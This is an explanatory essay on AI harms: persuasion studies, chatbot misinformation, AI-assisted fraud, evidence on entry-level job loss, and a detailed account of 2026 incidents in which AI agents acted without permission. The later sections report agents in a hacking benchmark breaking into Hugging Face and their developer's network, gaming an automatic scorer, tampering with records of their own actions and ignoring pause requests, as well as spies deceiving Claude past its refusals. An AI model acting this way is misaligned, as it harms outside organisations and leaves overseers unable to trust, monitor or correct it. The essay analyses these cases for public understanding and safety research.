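None of this shows that AI has altered an election. The participants discussed policies rather than choosing between candidates. They had also agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas voters can ignore campaign messages. In a real election, the other side may have a chatbot too. The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 points to an amount too small to detect for the human persuaders.

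Suppose a campaign in a state with a million voters persuades 20,000 of them to talk to its chatbot for 15 minutes, and each point on the attitude scale is worth a percentage point of votes, which is probably generous. The campaign would gain about 2,600 votes if all the conversations took place the day before the election, and about 380 if they took place the previous winter. The larger gain could decide a very close race, but most races are not that close.

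The calculation would change if people had such conversations every week. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots that often, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. They also point out that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems argue for. That would still be a human decision, but a few executives could make it for a very large audience.

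### Falsehoods that nobody intended

The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade people with information. Some made fewer false claims than the human persuaders, and others made far more. A campaign manager who wanted to persuade people using only true facts could therefore mislead them without meaning to if she used one of these models.

The separation is clearer when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. If a chatbot tells a voter that her polling station closes at nine when it actually closes at eight, she may arrive too late to vote. Nobody intended this harm, and it would not have happened if the chatbot had given the right time, as the company that made it wanted. By the two questions, this case has more in common with a misaligned superintelligence than with the Arup theft, though it is far less serious than a misaligned superintelligence would be.

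Misinformation is therefore not always a kind of misuse, and punishing propagandists would not have helped the woman reach her polling station on time. The AI Risk Repository's category of "false or misleading information" covers inadvertent misinformation, while deliberate disinformation falls under another category. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also lists risks to the integrity of information separately from misuse and crime, and judges that both have already caused considerable harm.

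Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots on common election falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Ahmed, one of the researchers, reports that the chatbots consistently argued against these conspiracy theories. But most of them could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. In further tests in October, chatbots would still make fake election images.

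These results concern different failures. A chatbot that makes a fake image on request is doing what the user asked, and the harm depends on what he means to do with it. When it fails to recognise a fake, it fails a user who wanted the truth. Familiar conspiracy theories may also be an easy test, since a chatbot can draw on journalists' many debunkings of them, whereas a local rumour that started this morning has no published correction.

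A person's ill will and an AI system's failure can also combine to cause harm. Suppose a propagandist makes a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, and a careful voter asks a chatbot whether it is real. The chatbot tells her that it is. She would not have been deceived if the propagandist had meant no harm, because there would have been no video, or if the chatbot had checked the video as she wanted.

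A chatbot that made fewer mistakes would have told the first woman the right closing time and warned the second about the video. It would not stop the propagandist from making another video, and it might help him more, because its articles would contain fewer of the errors that make an editor suspicious.

AI may also cause a structural harm, without anyone lying or making a mistake. Steve Geller, a book editor in Sacramento, told KPBS he feared that AI would become so convincing that voters would no longer know whom they were electing. If realistic synthetic video were cheap to make, people might stop trusting genuine video even if everyone used the synthetic kind for jokes and honest illustrations. A recording of a real bribe would then be weaker evidence. It is hard to say how much of today's distrust comes from AI.

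### What greater capability changes

So far AI seems to have changed the cost of deception more than people's reasons for it. IBTimes UK reports that Fred Davis, who makes campaign advertisements, said a scene that once cost about $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. At that price more campaigns can afford such scenes and can try several to see which works, but their reason for making them is the same as before.

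Lower costs matter most for crimes that need a lot of labour. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, according to the FBI. Scammers may spend a long time gaining a target's confidence before they steal anything, and gangs in Southeast Asia hold victims of human trafficking and force them to do much of this work. AI already lets scammers quickly produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient.

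These gangs also show that a fraud needs only its bosses to intend it. The workers who type the messages presumably don't want to rob anyone, and many would leave if they could. If an obedient chatbot took over the typing, the bosses' intention would matter just as much, but they would no longer need guards and dormitories, or risk a forced worker escaping, talking to the police or warning a victim.

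It is less clear whether greater capability would also make each deception more convincing. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's advantage came from writing a lot very quickly. A phone scam might not benefit in the same way, because a voice cannot speak 300 words in a second. But a scammer who clones the voice of someone the victim knows can exploit her trust in that person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers who wrote to each other, and they suggest that people may be more persuasive when their audience already trusts them.

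The larger change would be in how much of the deception the AI system carries out itself. In the Arup theft, it only supplied a recording. A chatbot that talks to a victim for weeks does more because it has to answer the victim's questions. An AI agent could in principle find victims, set up accounts, hold the conversations and move the money, and the criminal might only have to give it a one-sentence instruction. State-linked hackers who use AI agents to break into networks raise the same question about how much people still contribute.

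If a man commits fraud by giving an AI agent a one-sentence instruction, the harm still depends on him, because the agent would not have started without it. But the police would have less evidence. The Arup fraudster left behind an email and a series of messages, and members of a large gang can give evidence against one another. A man who typed one instruction might leave little trace outside the company that runs the agent. Investigators would rely more on that company's records, and its willingness to refuse the instruction would matter more.

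An agent with that much freedom could also do damage its criminal owner never wanted, like the imagined agent that disabled a hospital's computers while stealing files.

### What would show that AI had become the main cause

A large rise in losses would not show that fraud no longer depends on human intent. If criminals used AI to send ten times as many messages and stole ten times as much, AI would be a much better tool, but the losses would still stop if the criminals did. Finding an agent that had run a scam from beginning to end would not show this either if a person had told it to.

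A fraud that nobody wanted would be more telling. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to bring in as much money as possible by Friday, and it starts phoning pensioners and pretending to be their bank. She is horrified, and the agent's records show that she never asked for this. One such case would prove that an agent can commit fraud without anyone intending it. If such cases made up a substantial share of reported losses, it would no longer make sense to treat fraud as something that people do with AI.

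Investigators would have to read those records carefully, since a real fraudster would have reason to claim that the agent had acted on its own. They would also need to know whether the shopkeeper had ignored warnings. If she saw the first complaint and let the agent continue, she would no longer be innocent, and the harm from then on would depend partly on her.

It would be easier to find out whether AI had become necessary for deceptions that people do intend. When a company discovers that a gang or government is misusing its model, it can close their accounts. If the gang's income then collapsed and stayed low, AI had probably made those thefts possible. If the gang hired more people or switched to another model, we would learn less. OpenAI's removal of the Iranian operatives could be a small test of this kind, if researchers watched whether the operatives started writing as the invented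 journalists again without ChatGPT.

Of these harms, inadvertent falsehoods are the most likely to have AI as their main cause today. After an election, researchers could interview people who went to the wrong polling station or arrived after it had closed, and ask where they got their information. Some would have misread a letter, and a few might have fallen for a hoax. If unintended chatbot errors had misled more of them than anything else had, AI would already be the main cause of that harm, and arresting propagandists would do little to reduce it.

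## Why job loss does not fit the picture of humans misusing AI

People can lose work to AI without anyone wishing them harm, whereas fraud needs someone who wants to steal. Suppose an accounting firm buys software that enters invoices more cheaply than its bookkeepers can, and the bookkeepers spend more of their time answering clients' questions. When one of them retires a few months later, the manager sees that the others can cover her work and doesn't advertise the post, so the school-leaver who would have got the job never hears of it. The manager has broken no law, and the software has done what he bought it to do.

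Job loss from AI is a structural harm because neither a more obedient system nor a kinder manager would prevent it. There are exceptions, such as when a manager buys AI software to get rid of staff who have joined a union.

### From a replaced task to a lost job

Software replaces tasks, and most jobs consist of many tasks. At a hypothetical firm, 100 bookkeepers each work 40 hours a week and spend 16 of those hours entering invoices. Software that enters all the invoices replaces 1,600 hours of work a week and leaves 2,400. The effect on jobs depends on how much more bookkeeping people buy now that it is cheaper, and on what the firm's clients do with the money they save. Any new clients in this example previously did without a bookkeeper, so the firm isn't taking work from a rival.

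| Demand for the remaining work (invented figures) | Bookkeepers needed | Jobs lost at the firm | New jobs elsewhere | Change in total employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 60 | 40 | 15 | −25 |
| Grows by half | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Grows by two-thirds | 100 | 0 | 5 | +5 |

The software replaces the same tasks in every row, but total employment falls only in the first. In the second, ten people have still lost a job or missed out on one, and the ten new jobs may be in another town or need other skills. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about finance. When drafting, research and coding become faster, a firm can get the same output from fewer junior staff, or keep the team and do more work.

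Job losses may also show up before new jobs do. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) makes this argument, using American records from 1978 onwards to separate employment at existing firms from employment at new ones. An early count could therefore overstate the eventual loss.

Junior staff may be especially easy to do without. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) describes several possible reasons. AI may help beginners so much that a firm needs fewer of them, or it may do the simple tasks firms usually give them. Senior staff may supervise AI instead of a junior team. Employers may also keep their entry-level jobs but ask for skills that used to come with experience.

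Rost and Stephany tested how much the type of task matters in a summer 2026 experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for more entry-level work. About half the managers, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised, such as maintaining data. The others read that it needed judgement, such as preparing recommendations for individual clients. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring a junior at about 3.2 for the standardised work and about half a point lower for the work that needed judgement.

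Before the experiment, the managers had also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. About 63% expected no effect on entry-level hiring, 31% expected to hire fewer beginners and under 6% expected to hire more. For experienced staff, 25% expected AI to reduce their hiring and only 10% expected AI to increase it, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to check the AI's work. These answers are statements of intention, and managers may behave differently when they have a real vacancy.

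### What American payrolls show

The best-known evidence on actual employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of American firms until June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by *exposure*, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

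Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Employers hired fewer young workers for exposed jobs, as the accounting firm did when it left a post empty, but did not dismiss them more often than before. The 19% is not the share of young people whom AI has put out of work. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

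Pay changed much less than employment. Starting salaries for young workers showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI. This may be because employers find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut its salary. But the data cover only base pay, so they would miss a cut in bonuses.

Some of the evidence does point to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations in which it mostly does tasks for people from those in which it mostly helps people do them. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but showed no similar pattern in the second. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used American administrative records and found that, in the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

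But Tucker also found that hiring fell immediately after the release. That is surprisingly fast if AI was the cause, since few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. Some firms may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or something else may already have been reducing entry-level jobs.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think the other cause was largely remote work. Beginners learn partly by sitting near people who know the job, and a manager in the same office can more easily notice when they are stuck. If everyone works from home, training a junior takes more effort, and a firm may prefer to hire someone who needs less help.

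The effect of remote work is hard to separate from that of AI because the same jobs tend to be exposed to both. A software developer can work from home and give much of the work to a language model, whereas an electrician can do little of either. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires from low-exposure to high-exposure occupations. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

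The timing partly supports them. The economist David Deming notes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026) that the junior share of new hires in all four countries was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. AI can't have caused that part of the fall.

AI could still have caused some of the fall in young workers' employment after November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the occupations most exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic and then lost ground, and by November 2022 were roughly back to their 2018 and 2019 level relative to the least exposed. If the decline had only been a return to normal, it would have stopped there, but young workers' employment in these occupations fell by about another 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed.

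They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could with the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The two groups may disagree because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and classified people as junior by position and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll data and classified them by age. A 24-year-old hired as a senior developer would count as junior only by age.

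Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment also grew more slowly in AI-exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work alone can't easily explain this. Education is a bigger problem for their findings. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs fell from 18 points to 9. The pandemic may have left young graduates less well prepared, or AI may be best at what universities teach.

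### A gap in jobs without a rise in unemployment

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in American unemployment. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. The new graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, for instance because they had stopped looking, added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

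This is compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works at a hospital reception desk counts as employed in the household survey, even though there is one fewer young software developer on a payroll. In the ADP data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss in more exposed ones. The graduate may still have lost something that the unemployment rate doesn't measure, such as higher pay or training for a better job later.

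The payroll sample also has a higher share of large firms and highly exposed jobs than the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only about 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, where it could have been due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figure to the whole economy.

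Other results from 2026 are mixed. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that remote work, but not AI, helped to explain higher unemployment among young graduates. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes work by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in jobs exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen for young Americans without degrees, even though they are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Rost and Stephany cite a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements fell more in AI-exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for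 seniors.

AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American office jobs, but nobody can yet say how much of the decline is due to AI rather than to remote work and the pandemic. Very little evidence supports the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Lambert and Schindler regard their finding as good news, since managers can learn to train people who work from home. If remote work is the main cause, junior hiring should recover in firms that bring staff back to the office or get better at supervising them remotely. If AI is the main cause, hiring should stay low in those firms and fall further as the software improves. Researchers could test this by following firms that changed their office rules but used similar amounts of AI.

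### Employers' choice or competitive pressure

People who agree that AI displaces workers can still classify the harm differently. Job loss might result from choices employers and governments make about who gains from the technology, or from what the technology can do, in which case no single firm can avoid it while it has competitors.

Job loss is arguably a choice because employers can respond to the same software in different ways. In the invented example, the bookkeeping firm could use the time it saved to shorten everyone's week, train its staff for other work or employ fewer people. The German managers also gave different answers about the same task, and most expected no change in their hiring. If AI determined the decision, we would expect the managers to agree more.

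Competitive pressure is clearest when a rival has already automated. Suppose a translation agency pays its translators £40 a page and charges £50. A new agency has AI translate each page and pays someone to check it, which costs £15 in total, and charges £25. The first agency would lose £15 a page if it matched that price. Its owner can automate too, specialise in contracts and poetry that clients won't trust to a machine, or close. She may value her translators highly, but most of them will lose their jobs if she automates or closes, and if she specialises there may be too little work to keep them employed.

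If competition matters this much, jobs exposed to AI should disappear more slowly where employers face less of it. Figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues for young workers between 2022 and 2024 weakly support this. In professional, information and financial services, employment in the most exposed jobs did worse than in the least exposed by 23 percentage points in the payroll data and 21 in the Census Bureau survey. In education, health and public administration, the gap was only 7 points in the payroll data, and the most exposed jobs did better in the survey. But hospitals and schools differ from banks in many other ways, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for about half of that last result. A better test would compare firms that do the same work but have different numbers of rivals.

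The two classifications conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. The owner of the translation agency may have no real choice about automating, but her government can choose how to respond. It could tax some of the £25 a page that clients now save to pay for retraining, or leave the translators to manage alone. AI's capabilities and competition can explain why the translators lost their jobs, but they became poor because of a political decision. Job loss can therefore have a structural cause even when a government could have reduced the harm.

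Job loss from AI is not misuse. Preventing misuse means stopping a person from doing what he wants with AI, such as stealing from a pensioner. Stopping the owner of a translation agency from using lawful translation software would protect her translators only until her clients moved to a cheaper agency.

### Unemployment and superintelligence

The abilities that would let AI replace most office workers would also help it escape human control. People are now paid to write software, run long projects and persuade others, so a system that could do nearly all cognitive work could do these things too. A misaligned system could use the same skills to copy itself to other computers or persuade an engineer not to switch it off.

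But mass unemployment and loss of control could each happen without the other. An obedient system could put most office workers out of work, perhaps sooner than an unreliable one would. The German managers rated the importance of human checks on AI output at 4.3 out of 5 for standardised tasks, and slightly higher for complex ones. People are needed for this checking partly because AI makes mistakes, so a system that reliably did what its users wanted would leave them less of it to do.

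A loss of control could also come before any mass unemployment. A company might lose control of a misaligned superintelligence in the laboratory, before any customer had used it to replace workers. Low unemployment is therefore poor evidence that a takeover is far off. A change in which tasks employers give to AI would be more informative. If managers became as willing to use AI for work that needs judgement as for data entry, and the work turned out well, systems would have gained some of the abilities that a takeover requires, though this would not show what goals they had.

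AISafety.info ranks takeover above unemployment because a takeover could kill everyone. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an article on the site, also gives a reason to expect unemployment to be a less lasting problem. If humanity survived, AI might soon produce so much that nobody needed to work to live. Machines took work from weavers and bank tellers in the past, but technology also created new jobs, and the changes were slow enough for people to retrain. AI might replace most white-collar jobs much faster, which could bring a brutal transition and social unrest.

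That last step depends on who owns what the machines produce. A country could have more than enough food and housing for everyone, yet people without wages might still be unable to pay for them. Abundance would make it cheaper to support these people, but somebody would still have to decide to do so. People may find it harder to insist on that support once nobody needs their labour, which is the worry behind gradual disempowerment.

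Labour advocates tend to start with the people who are struggling now. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened, but the Youth Unemployment Crisis Is Already Here* makes the same point in its title, and the point holds whether or not AI is the cause. An advocate could reply to AISafety.info that severity is a poor guide to what to do next. A government can already help a 23-year-old who has applied for 500 jobs, through paid apprenticeships for example, while people still disagree about whether anyone will build a superintelligence and what would make it safe. That help would also be worth giving if an AI takeover never happened.

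This is a good argument for acting on unemployment, but it doesn't refute the ranking. If the chance of a takeover is substantial, extinction is the worse danger, because an unemployed person can find work again and a government can correct a bad policy. But the ranking is no reason to neglect apprenticeships, since few of the teachers and employers who would run them could work on alignment.

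## What the 2026 incidents of AI agents acting without permission show

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies reported that their agents had broken into the computers of organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Earlier examples of AI systems causing harm that nobody wanted were either small, such as a chatbot giving the wrong closing time for a polling station, or hypothetical. Fraud and job loss provide little evidence about this kind of harm, because fraud requires a person who intends to steal and job loss can happen even when software does exactly what it is told.

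### A hacking campaign that people directed

An earlier case looks similar but has a different cause. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

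People chose the targets and built the system that set Claude to work on attacking them. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers also deceived it about who they were and what the work was for. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, including sorting the stolen data by its value to a spy. People stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

Those percentages measure how much of the work Claude did, not who wanted the attack. The people directing Claude did little of the work, but the attack would not have happened without them. Claude made mistakes that a human spy might not, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

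The campaign belongs with the Arup theft on the two questions about cause, because the campaign would not have happened if the spies had not intended harm, and a more obedient system would have helped them more.

### What OpenAI asked its agents to do

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days, and they reported on the breach in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers work for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

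OpenAI tested how well its models could hack so that it could decide which safeguards they needed before release. It gave the agents ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. Each exercise required the agent to retrieve a hidden code by using a particular flaw in a program. Under the instructions, any other method counted as failure. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. It did not apply all the safeguards that protect its public products.

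ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of its exercises use programs that nobody can break in the intended way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them left a request for help in a part of OpenAI's network that other agents could read. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there.

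By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. These agents ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, as well as credentials for its internal messaging system. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

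Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI's agents had used and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched on these exercises. The 1,200 were only the agents that found the message board, so 700 out of 1,200 is not the rate of disobedience among all the agents. Once the attack was under way, though, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in.

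### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a main cause of the incident. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden code for any exercise, but they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the code.

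The agents had misunderstood the test. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the agents that already had the right code gained nothing by breaking into another company.

The investigators inferred this motive from the reasoning that the models wrote before acting. That reasoning also shows agents recognising that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then cited its goal as a reason to continue. Another hesitated until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. Of the few that behaved better, some read the board, objected to what was happening and left, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

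Agents also risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others, which is odd if each cared only about its own score. OpenAI thinks the habit of collaborating spread from training in which it had deliberately taught agents to work together. Some of the agents called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", but these names are weaker evidence of a shared purpose than the risks the agents took for each other. The names may mean little, because they could have come from science fiction. Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, mentions a suggestion that AI systems learn how to behave from the science fiction in their training data.

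At least a fifth of the agents in the sample expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. They were trying to mislead the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent that falsifies records for a test score also misleads the engineers who rely on them.

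The evidence for this account of the motive is good but not conclusive. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, so they used AI agents to search them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the rest had run on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out. They also could not question the research model. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, so almost everything they saw dated from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May.

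### Other cases from 2026

Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of the runs.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described incidents involving the British institute and another organisation, Irregular, as separate from the Hugging Face breach. More reports followed in the autumn. *AI #189*, by the commentator thezvi, lists cases of OpenAI models taking data from various websites, along with new disclosures by OpenAI of misaligned behaviour.

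These incidents don't establish a trend. Companies decide which tests to run, how many safeguards to leave on and what to publish, and after July they had good reason to look harder for misbehavior. A rise in reports could mean that agents misbehave more often or that more people are checking.

### Whether anyone wanted the harm

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the harm was unintended. It would not have occurred if the agents had kept to the method in their instructions. Based on the two questions, the breach therefore belongs in the same category as a misaligned superintelligence and in a different one from the Chinese espionage campaign, although the agents in both incidents were doing much the same kind of work.

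Incidents in tests that people set up incorrectly are harder to classify. Suppose a company tells an agent to break into a mock business in a closed exercise, but a technician has connected the exercise to the internet by mistake. The agent finds a real firm with the same name and breaks into that instead. The company didn't want this result, so the case still belongs in the same category. But the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, and with the same goal it would have left the firm alone if it had known the firm was real.

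Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack don't have the soldier's excuse, because their reasoning shows they knew the target was a real company outside their task.

AI has already caused harm that no human wanted, even if we leave out chatbot errors. Agents harmed a company through a long series of deliberate steps, and some of them had written down the reason not to take those steps. People can still disagree about why it happened.

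### Misaligned agents

CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and for the code that graded them. Training then reinforced this behaviour, apparently because it sometimes raised their scores. OpenAI had wanted agents that solve problems, and it partly got agents that seek high scores by any means that works. The agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests had failed in the same way, in a much smaller environment.

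The attack also fits Bostrom's claim that agents with many different goals have the same reasons to acquire power. Some agents stopped working on their exercises and looked for access and credentials that might be useful to the group later, even though passing a test has nothing to do with owning another company's passwords. A reader of Planned Obsolescence, the blog where one of the investigators gave a personal view of the incident, said that a system that tries very hard to finish a task can find that hiding information or influencing its evaluator helps.

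### Careless people

Other readers see an accident with a powerful tool. OpenAI had its agents hack, gave them exercises that could not be solved, and let some agents run for days. It had software that reads agents' reasoning and reports trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

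OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. They repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. The title of an article from IANS, a cybersecurity advisory firm, summarizes this interpretation: *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

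The best evidence for this interpretation is an experiment OpenAI ran after the breach, in which it measured how often the model compromised its surroundings during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. If these settings make that much difference, the people who choose them have a great deal of control.

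### Why both can be true

OpenAI is rightly blamed for the negligence that let its agents' behaviour reach Hugging Face. But the agents behaved that way in the first place because they were misaligned.

The two explanations differ more in what they predict. If carelessness was the main problem, monitoring, stricter access and solvable exercises should largely fix it, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. If misalignment was the main problem, these measures will work only as long as they improve as fast as the agents do. The agents in July got out partly by finding previously unknown security flaws in a system OpenAI had tested. That favours the misalignment explanation, though OpenAI had given the agents plenty of time and very little supervision.

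Even the hundredfold reduction might not prevent a similar incident. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of agents misbehave under the loose settings. A hundredfold reduction would lower that to 0.05%, or ten agents out of 20,000. That would be a great improvement, but in July a single agent's request for help was enough to start the message board.

### Limits of the evidence

The agents were far from superintelligent. They spent days on an elaborate plan to fool a check that did not exist, without noticing that they already had what they needed. Some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. Much of what they achieved came from hundreds of them trying things at once and sharing the results.

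People did not lose control permanently, either. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases with no clear way to regain it, and OpenAI regained it by stopping the tests and locking away the research model. Much of the attack had already faded by 12 July, because the agents had found little of use at Hugging Face and many of their runs had ended. But OpenAI was not yet trying to stop the agents, so the incident doesn't show how they would have reacted to an attempt. For eleven days after that first request for help, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. The company now says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

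There is no sign that any agent wished to harm humanity, or even Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). This counts against stories about hostile machines, but not against MIRI's argument, which never relied on hostility. The agents harmed Hugging Face because doing so helped them achieve something else. They lacked the power to do much worse, and the investigators did not examine whether they would have been willing to.

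### How opinion moved

Several people took the danger more seriously after the summer. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama changed his mind in September 2026, though he had written in an earlier essay for the magazine Persuasion that learning more about the future of AI had made him better appreciate its dangers. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, a column in The American Conservative, Day (2026) urged Americans not to let political polarisation stop them from thinking carefully about AI. The investigator who wrote for Planned Obsolescence called the breach "a major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last.

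Others thought the reaction had gone too far. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) accepted that anxiety about AI is rational but called ten days of public discussion in September "absurd and irresponsible". In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) warned that people who simply believe the predictions of extinction will miss the damage AI could do to the economy and society.

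Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, was the least worried. When Mounk asked him about the Hugging Face breach, he did not completely rule out that AI could wipe out humanity, but he compared the chance to that of aliens landing tomorrow. He regards biological and nuclear war as real existential risks, but thinks the existential risk from AI is an invention of science fiction.

Kaplan is right that data theft is very far from extinction, and one incident should not move anyone's estimate of existential risk from near zero to near certainty. But the comparison with aliens has become less apt, because OpenAI has published a detailed timeline of how its agents ignored their instructions and broke into another company, while there has been no alien landing of even a small kind. The breach is evidence about one step in the argument for existential risk, that training can give a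 system goals its developers did not want. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. In November the World Internet Conference still judged that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks were "insufficiently understood".

### What would tell the explanations apart

A useful experiment would give agents the same kind of work without the impossible exercises. About 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of continuing. If agents with a way to give up stayed within their limits, even in situations unlike their training, bad test design would explain most of what happened. Test design would be a weak explanation if agents with solvable exercises also went outside their limits because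 it was quicker.

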